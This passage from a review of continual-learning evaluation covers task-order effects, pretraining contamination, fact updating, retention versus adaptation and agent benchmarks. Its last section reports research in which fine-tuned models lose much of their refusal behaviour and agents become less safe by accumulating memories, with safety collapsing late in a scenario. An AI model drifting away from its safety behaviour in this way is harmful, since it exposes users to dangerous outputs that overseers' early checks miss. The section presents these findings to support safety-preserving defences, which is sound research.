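Scores on Chen and colleagues' hard sequences are a poor forecast of the accuracy that users would see. HiDe-Prompt scores 62.5 on these sequences and 84.9 on the separate test. Chen and colleagues argue that the sequences resemble real use because they mix similar tasks with dissimilar ones, but a shop that adds new products to an image classifier doesn't choose them because they are hard to classify. The hard sequences are more useful as a stress test, especially when a failure would have serious consequences.

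The search can also target one method at a time to find its weakness. Replay methods did worst on sequences of similar tasks, while LAE, which averages weights over time, did worst on sequences with abrupt changes. Someone who knows which kind of sequence to expect could use these results to choose a method, even one that ranks lower overall.

Testing only hard task sequences doesn't show how a method usually performs, but a few random sequences can miss its worst results. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much random sampling can miss in *The Lie of the Average*. They split six classes into three ordered tasks of two, which can be done in 6! / (2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 ways, and tested every one. On classes from CIFAR-100, HiDe-Prompt's accuracy ranged from 72.5 to 91.2 across all 90 sequences, but only from 79.7 to 90.7 across three random ones, the number papers commonly test.

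A small sample of task orders can miss the extremes and so reverse a comparison. Among methods without pretraining, EWC had a better worst case than DER on the three random orders (26.2 against 24.2), but DER's was better over all 90 orders (16.8 against 12.5). RanPAC stayed between 98.5 and 98.8, so almost any sample of orders would have been enough.

Lai and colleagues propose using the same three runs for an easy order, a random one and a hard one. They measure the similarity of class names with CLIP's text encoder. The hard order puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task, which makes neighbouring tasks dissimilar, and the easy order spreads similar classes across tasks. For HiDe-Prompt, this gave an estimated range of 73.0 to 90.8, very close to the true range. For DER, however, the estimated worst case was 26.4, even further from the true value than the random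 estimate. The test was also very small, with only six classes, and nobody can check the true extremes for 100 classes.

### Overlap with pretraining data

If a model was pretrained on a test task, or on something very close to it, every metric changes. In this invented example, a model reaches similar accuracy on two tasks just after training, but the second task overlaps with its pretraining data.

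| Task | Before training | Just after | At the end | Gain | Forgetting | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the model | 50 | 90 | 75 | 40 | 15 | 38% |
| Overlaps with pretraining | 85 | 92 | 88 | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The overlap raises the starting score and therefore any measure of zero-shot accuracy. The model has learned only 7 points, but its new-task accuracy looks excellent. It has also lost more than half of what it learned, a larger share than on the new task. Forgetting still looks small, partly because the task requires little change to the weights and partly because the abilities behind the score came from pretraining rather than the sequence.

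Gido van de Ven made a similar point about a network's internal features at a Dagstuhl seminar in October 2025. According to the seminar report by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, he argued that forgetting in these features can be small in absolute terms but, relative to how much the network had learned, tends to be just as catastrophic as forgetting in the outputs.

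Overlap between a control set and the pretraining data can instead exaggerate the damage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions into a language model's pretraining text. Scores rose with the number of repetitions. Later training could erase this advantage, though some of it survived for questions repeated 144 times. A similar model whose control score falls during a task sequence may therefore have lost memorised answers rather than the ability the test is meant to measure.

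Several common tests may be contaminated. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) compared benchmark questions with a large collection of educational web text. It found little overlap for PIQA but very high overlap for some questions in MMLU and especially BoolQ. All three are control tests in TRACE. High overlap doesn't prove that the text reveals the answer, but contamination seems to be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that recent language models, before any post-training, could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt.

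*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that zero-shot accuracy was about 14 points higher on ImageNet test images that had near-copies in the pretraining data than on the rest. The near-copies may not explain the whole gap, because images that appear in many places online may also be easier to recognise.

One remedy is to remove the overlap before pretraining. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) removed the 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes that resembled classes in the test datasets, then pretrained a model on the other 611. Pretraining still changed the ranking. Without it, DER++ scored 46.9 and PASS scored 32.4, but with it they scored 66.9 and 68.3. A change in ranking after pretraining therefore doesn't prove overlap, since good general features can help some methods more than others. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) reused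 the list of 389 classes to check that its gains didn't come from overlap.

Few evaluators can afford to pretrain a model again. *Class Incremental Learning with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) instead uses CLIP's image encoder in place of a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, whose classes overlap with CIFAR-100's. This removes a known overlap but may introduce an unknown one, because CLIP's pretraining data aren't public. Choosing hard tasks, as CLDyB does, can't rule out overlap either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is only a rough guide to overlap, since a task may be easy even if it wasn't in the pretraining data, or hard even if it was.

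One check that takes little compute is to measure how accurately images can be classified using the pretrained features without further training. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) tested a classifier that stores the average feature of each class and assigns every image to the nearest one. Its final accuracy can't depend on task order, because adding a class never changes the averages of the others. It beat DSDM, a continual learning method that uses the same features, on CIFAR-10 and the object dataset CORe50, but lost on CIFAR-100. When a method barely beats this baseline, most of its accuracy comes from pretraining.

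### The cost of a reliable ranking

Most of these checks require many more training runs, and researchers already find evaluation too expensive. The Dagstuhl participants noted that evaluating a large pretrained model can easily cost more than fine-tuning it, and that even the most comprehensive benchmarks cover only a small part of what the model can do. They suggested smaller sets of tests that cover a wide range of abilities, and ways to estimate forgetting from changes in a model's weights or internal features.

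They also called current benchmarks "often artificial" and asked for tests based on real applications, such as adapting a model to one person over time or removing private information from it. Kanan and colleagues want these benchmarks to include realistic limits on compute, as FoMo-in-Flux does. The kind of forgetting that matters most would depend on the application, so a single ranking of methods might not be useful to everyone.

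Tuning could also be shortened. For CLDyB, Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings on the first three tasks and kept them for the other seven. This avoids using data from later tasks and takes far less compute than 150 full runs. The settings could still work poorly if the early tasks are unlike the later ones, as when EASE was tuned on birds. An evaluator could test such a shortcut by running a few methods under both the short and the full protocol and calculating τ between the two rankings.

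## When old answers should change: testing updates to facts as well as retention

Every experiment so far has used questions whose correct answers stay the same. A photograph of a heron will always show a heron, so a model that changes a correct answer has made a mistake. But many facts change. After a company appoints a new chief executive, a model that still names the old one is wrong, even though it has retained what it learned.

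### How an old answer key penalises a correct update

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 questions in November, and by February the correct answers to 20 of them have changed. After training on November's facts, a model answers 90 correctly, 72 of the 80 whose answers will stay the same and 18 of the 20 whose answers will change. The table shows four possible results of then training it on February's facts.

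| Outcome | Stable facts right (of 80) | Changed facts, old answer (of 20) | Changed facts, new answer (of 20) | Score, November key | Score, February key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 72 | 18 | 0 | 90 | 72 |
| Correct update | 72 | 0 | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Damage, no update | 54 | 18 | 0 | 72 | 54 |
| Update with damage | 54 | 0 | 18 | 54 | 72 |

With the November answer key, backward transfer is −18 for both the model that updated correctly and the model that was only damaged, while the model that learned nothing gets a perfect 0. The February key corrects that ranking, but the first and last models both score 72. We need separate scores for changed and stable facts to distinguish all four models.

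*Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) already separated unchanging facts from updated and new ones. Its summary measure, FUAR, is the number of unchanging facts forgotten divided by the number updated or newly acquired. The last model in the table would score 18 / 18 = 1, or one fact lost for each one gained. FUAR can't rank a model that changes nothing, because the ratio is then 0 / 0.

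*Carpe Diem* (2023) also scores models on outdated answers, where the ideal score is close to zero. Most of the methods it tested scored about as well on the outdated answers as on the updated ones. Given a choice between the two, the models picked the outdated answer more than half the time. In their theoretical work, Sanati and colleagues likewise require that a measure of forgetting not count a justified change of belief as a loss.

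### Eight ways to carry experience forward

A system can update a fact without changing the model's weights, for example by putting the new fact in a prompt. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the field as shifting from learning in weights to learning that may also be stored in memory, skills and prompts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares methods that change the weights with methods that don't on the language model Qwen3-8B, using one accuracy table with a row 0 and the usual measures of forward and backward transfer.

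| Family | Method | What it passes to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | GEPA | An instruction that it rewrites and tests repeatedly |
| | ACE | A list of advice that it edits item by item |
| Supervised training | SFT (plain fine-tuning) | All the weights |
| | SDFT (self-distillation) | All the weights, with the previous stage's model as teacher |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | All the weights, after rewarding the better of several answers |
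| | SDPO | All the weights, after training on pairs of better and worse answers |
| Context compression | Cartridges | A compressed block of data, which the model loads before each prompt |
| | In-place TTT | Small weight changes made while reading, then reset |

The last two rows, Cartridges and In-place TTT, need some qualification because both methods train on the data from all stages so far, which gives them something like unlimited replay. The other six methods train only on the current stage's data. Cartridges starts a new block at every stage. The appendix describes In-place TTT as passing its trained weights to the next stage, although the main text stresses the resets.

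The study gives every method the same compute budget per stage, but the appendix lists quite different amounts of training. The four methods that train all the weights take about 16 steps of 32 examples. In-place TTT takes 50 steps of 64 sequences, and Cartridges generates and trains on 8,192 synthetic conversations. The comparison is therefore less strict than the one in FoMo-in-Flux, which counted operations and memory.

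### Tool use, finance and biology

The first test trains each method on 500 examples of tool use, then 500 financial questions, then 500 biology questions. GEPA gained almost 40 points on finance during the second stage and lost nearly all of them during the third. ACE showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. SDPO finished above its starting scores on finance and biology. SDFT and SDPO both kept tool use at around 55 to 60 percent.

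GEPA's loss differs from ordinary forgetting because the model's weights never changed. Anyone who had saved the finance prompt could restore the finance score immediately. When the task is known, keeping three prompts would take almost no resources, so the result mainly shows that one evolving prompt is a poor way to handle three unrelated tasks.

As in TRACE, some of the rise and fall may come from differences in answer format between the three tasks. A model can learn a format quickly from a prompt and lose it just as quickly when the prompt is next rewritten.

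All methods went through the three tasks in the same order. Averages over other orders are promised in the appendix but missing from it, so another order might favour a different method. The test sets are also small. The tool-use set has 50 questions, so one answer changes the score by two percentage points and could decide whether a method finished "at or above" its starting score.

### Changed and stable facts from Wikipedia

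For the second test, the study compares four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Each of the three intervals between snapshots supplies 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. Another 50 facts that stayed the same throughout serve as a control and never appear in the question-and-answer training data.

GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring 0.18 in the first interval and 0.24 in the third, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, the most reliable method on the three tasks, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on stable facts. GRPO improved on changed facts by 1.6 points on average, and by 6.2 in its best interval, without a matching loss on stable ones. The two compression methods changed little. The study concludes that methods built for stability resist updating, a failure it calls "catastrophic memorizing".

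But many of the "changed facts" come from Wikipedia editors reformatting entries or reordering lists, not from changes in the world. In one of the study's examples, the question is which city is São Paulo's twin, and the expected answer is Buenos Aires. São Paulo has many twin cities, so a different answer isn't necessarily out of date.

The appendix repeats the test using only types of fact with a single checkable answer. It also uses a language model to remove cosmetic edits, rewrites the questions and gives partial credit. With these changes, the tradeoff mostly disappears. SDFT stays level with the original model on stable facts but does not improve on changed ones. SDPO and GRPO reach about 0.22 on changed facts in the last interval, compared with 0.17 for the original model, and lose little or nothing on stable ones.

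The cleaner test is better evidence, although it uses a single random seed and changes several things at once. Its results suggest that these methods mostly failed to learn the new facts, which is a different problem from damaging old ones. The abstract and conclusion still rely on the noisier test.

It is also unclear whether the test can measure updating, because the study lists its 500 training facts and 50 test facts separately and doesn't say whether they overlap. If they don't, a model would have to name one city's new mayor after learning only about another city's, which it can't do. GEPA may have had an advantage because it chose its prompts by their scores on a validation set that contained changed facts. Reworded questions about the facts each method had trained on would test updating more fairly.

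### Company filings and web tasks

The third test covers gradual change. The model must say whether a company's share price rose or fell in the 30 days after it filed its annual report. Each method trains on one year's filings at a time, from 2015 to 2020, and is then tested on all six years. The original model is right about half the time.

SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 percent by the end, while its accuracy on past years stayed near 50. Cartridges stayed between 55 and 58 percent on both. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years, which the study attributes to learning from noise.

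SDFT's result is weaker than it looks. The data end in 2020, so the last score for "future years" can only come from that year's 50 test filings, and 62 percent means 31 correct predictions. Random guessing would get at least 31 right about 6 percent of the time, and comparing eight methods makes it more likely that at least one would score that high by chance. The set of future years also shrinks at every stage, so accuracy could rise just because 2020 was easier to predict. Subtracting the original model's accuracy on the same years would remove that effect.

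In the last test, agents carry out chains of actions in web applications. In Gmail, for example, an agent creates a label, renames it and applies it to an email, so a mistake in one step can make the next one fail. On three-step chains, ACE raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0 percent on the same chains, but only to 6.7 percent on ten-step chains.

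Only ACE learned from the agent's own attempts, though the study presents both results as experience that builds up. Qwen3-8B learned to imitate successful attempts by larger models, which is ordinary training on good examples. ACE's evaluation had no held-out chains, so some of its advice may apply only to the tasks that produced it.

### When retention is the wrong objective

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, question whether a continual learner should try to keep everything. Most methods for reducing forgetting are designed to match a model trained jointly on all tasks so far. This makes sense if future tasks will resemble past ones, but if the world changes permanently, old data can pull the model towards answers that no longer apply.

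They judge a learner by its average error on the data it faces at each moment, so accuracy on an old task counts only if that task comes back. They then compare two extremes. The joint learner trains on a mixture of all tasks so far. The independent learner returns to its initial weights at every new task and trains only on that task. The benefit of memory has two parts:

Benefit of memory = (start-up cost without memory − start-up cost with memory) − lasting penalty

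The start-up cost is the extra error while a learner is still settling into a task, averaged over the task's length. The lasting penalty is how much worse the joint learner remains once both have settled. Longer tasks dilute the start-up cost but not the penalty, so if the penalty is positive, there is a break-even length:

Break-even length = (total start-up error without memory − total start-up error with memory) / lasting penalty

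Suppose the independent learner makes 300 extra errors on each task before it settles and the joint learner makes 60, but the joint learner's final error rate is 2 percentage points higher. The break-even length is (300 − 60) / 0.02 = 12,000 steps. Memory reduces total errors only on tasks shorter than that.

The experiments fit this account. On CLEAR, which contains photographs of ten classes from 2004 to 2014, the joint learner averaged 68.1 percent and the independent learner 46.5 percent with 3,000 steps per task. With 12,000 steps, the gap shrank from about 22 points to 9. On five unrelated image datasets, the independent learner scored higher, 47.0 to 43.0. It also had a higher success rate on ten simulated robot tasks, 51.4 percent to 27.4 percent, but that comparison uses one task order and the results vary widely.

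The argument assumes that the learner knows when a new task begins, that training settles within each task, and that both learners get the same number of updates. The equal number of updates is demanding for the joint learner, because by the tenth task of equal length, only a tenth of its training examples come from the current task. The exact formulas also require a simple bowl-shaped loss, and Lanzillota and colleagues say their experiments support the extension to deep networks without proving it. They leave plain fine-tuning for later work.

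They also stress that showing retention isn't always best does not show that it is harmful. In their theory, the best learner keeps everything if tasks vary within fixed bounds, and keeps only the latest task if the world moves steadily in one direction. If the world drifts at random, the best learner keeps a limited window of recent tasks. In one simulation, the ideal window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, but only two when each lasted 100 steps.

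A pretrained model would naturally be reset to its pretrained checkpoint. Even the independent learner would then keep its general abilities, so the argument against retention applies mainly to what the model learns during the sequence.

### Separating ability from improvement

A strong model can score well on a sequence of tasks without learning anything from it. To measure the improvement that comes from learning, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) runs each system twice, once keeping its experience from question to question and once starting afresh every time.

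Gain = average reward with experience − average reward with resets

Normalised gain = gain / (maximum reward − average reward with resets)

The six tasks are database queries, software repairs, radio monitoring, disease studies, sales forecasts and poker. Each has a hidden pattern that earlier questions reveal, such as a poker opponent who never folds. Asawa (2026) explains in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that a series of competition mathematics problems would be unsuitable because solving one doesn't necessarily help with the next.

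The database task tests updating most directly. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. After question 20, a simulated migration adds a new price column, splits the dates in one table and renames another table. The agent then has to discard some of what it learned and keep the rest. The coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 with resets, so its normalised gain was 0.346 / 0.795, or 43.6 percent. This figure covers questions from before and after the migration, so by itself it doesn't show how well the agent updated.

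The next table gives averages over all six tasks for six of the twelve systems. To make rewards comparable, the benchmark expresses them as a share of the possible improvement over the score of GPT-5.4 with resets.

| Memory | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost per full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30 |
| Full history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18 |
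| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $39 |
| Mem0 (retrieves stored notes) | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $63 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $32 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for reward, but with GPT-5.4 the gains of Mem0 and full history are nearly equal. The error margins are also wide (±9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with full history), so the order of the top three is uncertain. Some scores have since changed considerably. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the notepad system with Sonnet has a reward of 13.2 percent, up from 3.5.

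In poker, where earlier opponents return later in the sequence, five of the twelve systems won less with experience than without it.

Gain can also be misleading by itself. In the disease studies, the notepad system with Sonnet had the largest gain of all twelve systems but the lowest reward. Its total was −0.78 with experience and −1.58 with resets, so most of its apparent learning was recovery from a very low baseline. The benchmark runs the version with resets only once per task, so a baseline that is low by chance can inflate the gain.

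The sequences are short enough that keeping the full history is practical, and Asawa doesn't expect this approach to be the final answer. None of the systems updates its weights, so we can't yet tell from the benchmark whether training would do better than memory. The models tested date from April 2026 or earlier.

Newer benchmarks use related designs. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares sequential and independent runs on five streams of 100 tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and the best system clears 47.7 percent of the levels. A clearance rate like this mixes initial ability with learning unless the same system is also run without its earlier experience. (The similarly named CL-bench, which Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page tracks, tests learning from material in a single prompt.)

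### What should persist whatever changes

One objection to the case against retention is that some abilities should survive every update. For example, a model that learns a new tax rule should still be able to do arithmetic and should still refuse dangerous requests. Lanzillota and colleagues accept that retention remains the right standard when memory matters for more than current performance.

A model's safety can decline even when the training data are harmless. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, then law, then programming. The model's safety score, an average of tests of refusal, truthfulness and social bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Its MMLU score fell only from 46.1 to 44.8, so a control set of exam questions would have revealed almost none of the damage. The newer Mistral-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

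In this experiment, protecting safety only slightly reduced performance on the new domains. Mixing 10 percent safety data into each stage raised the final safety score to 64.8. SafeAnchor, which keeps updates away from the weight directions that matter most for safety, reached a safety score of 85.2 and scored 61.4 on the new domains, compared with 62.7 for plain LoRA.

Methods against forgetting won't necessarily provide this protection. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that they usually aim to preserve learned tasks, not alignment. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents could become less safe just by accumulating memories, even when their weights didn't change. In one service scenario, safety was steady until it collapsed at round 60, so a test after the first few rounds would have missed the problem.

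Neither the eight-method comparison nor Continual Learning Bench includes a safety test. Guo and colleagues treat safety as a limit, requiring the score after every stage to stay within a set fraction of the original. This is better than adding a safety score to an average, where large gains elsewhere could hide a dangerous loss. An evaluator could set the same kind of limit for arithmetic or other general skills, and compare results on changed and stable facts only for methods that stay within it. The safety tests would occasionally need new answer keys, since a company may have good reasons to change what its model refuses.
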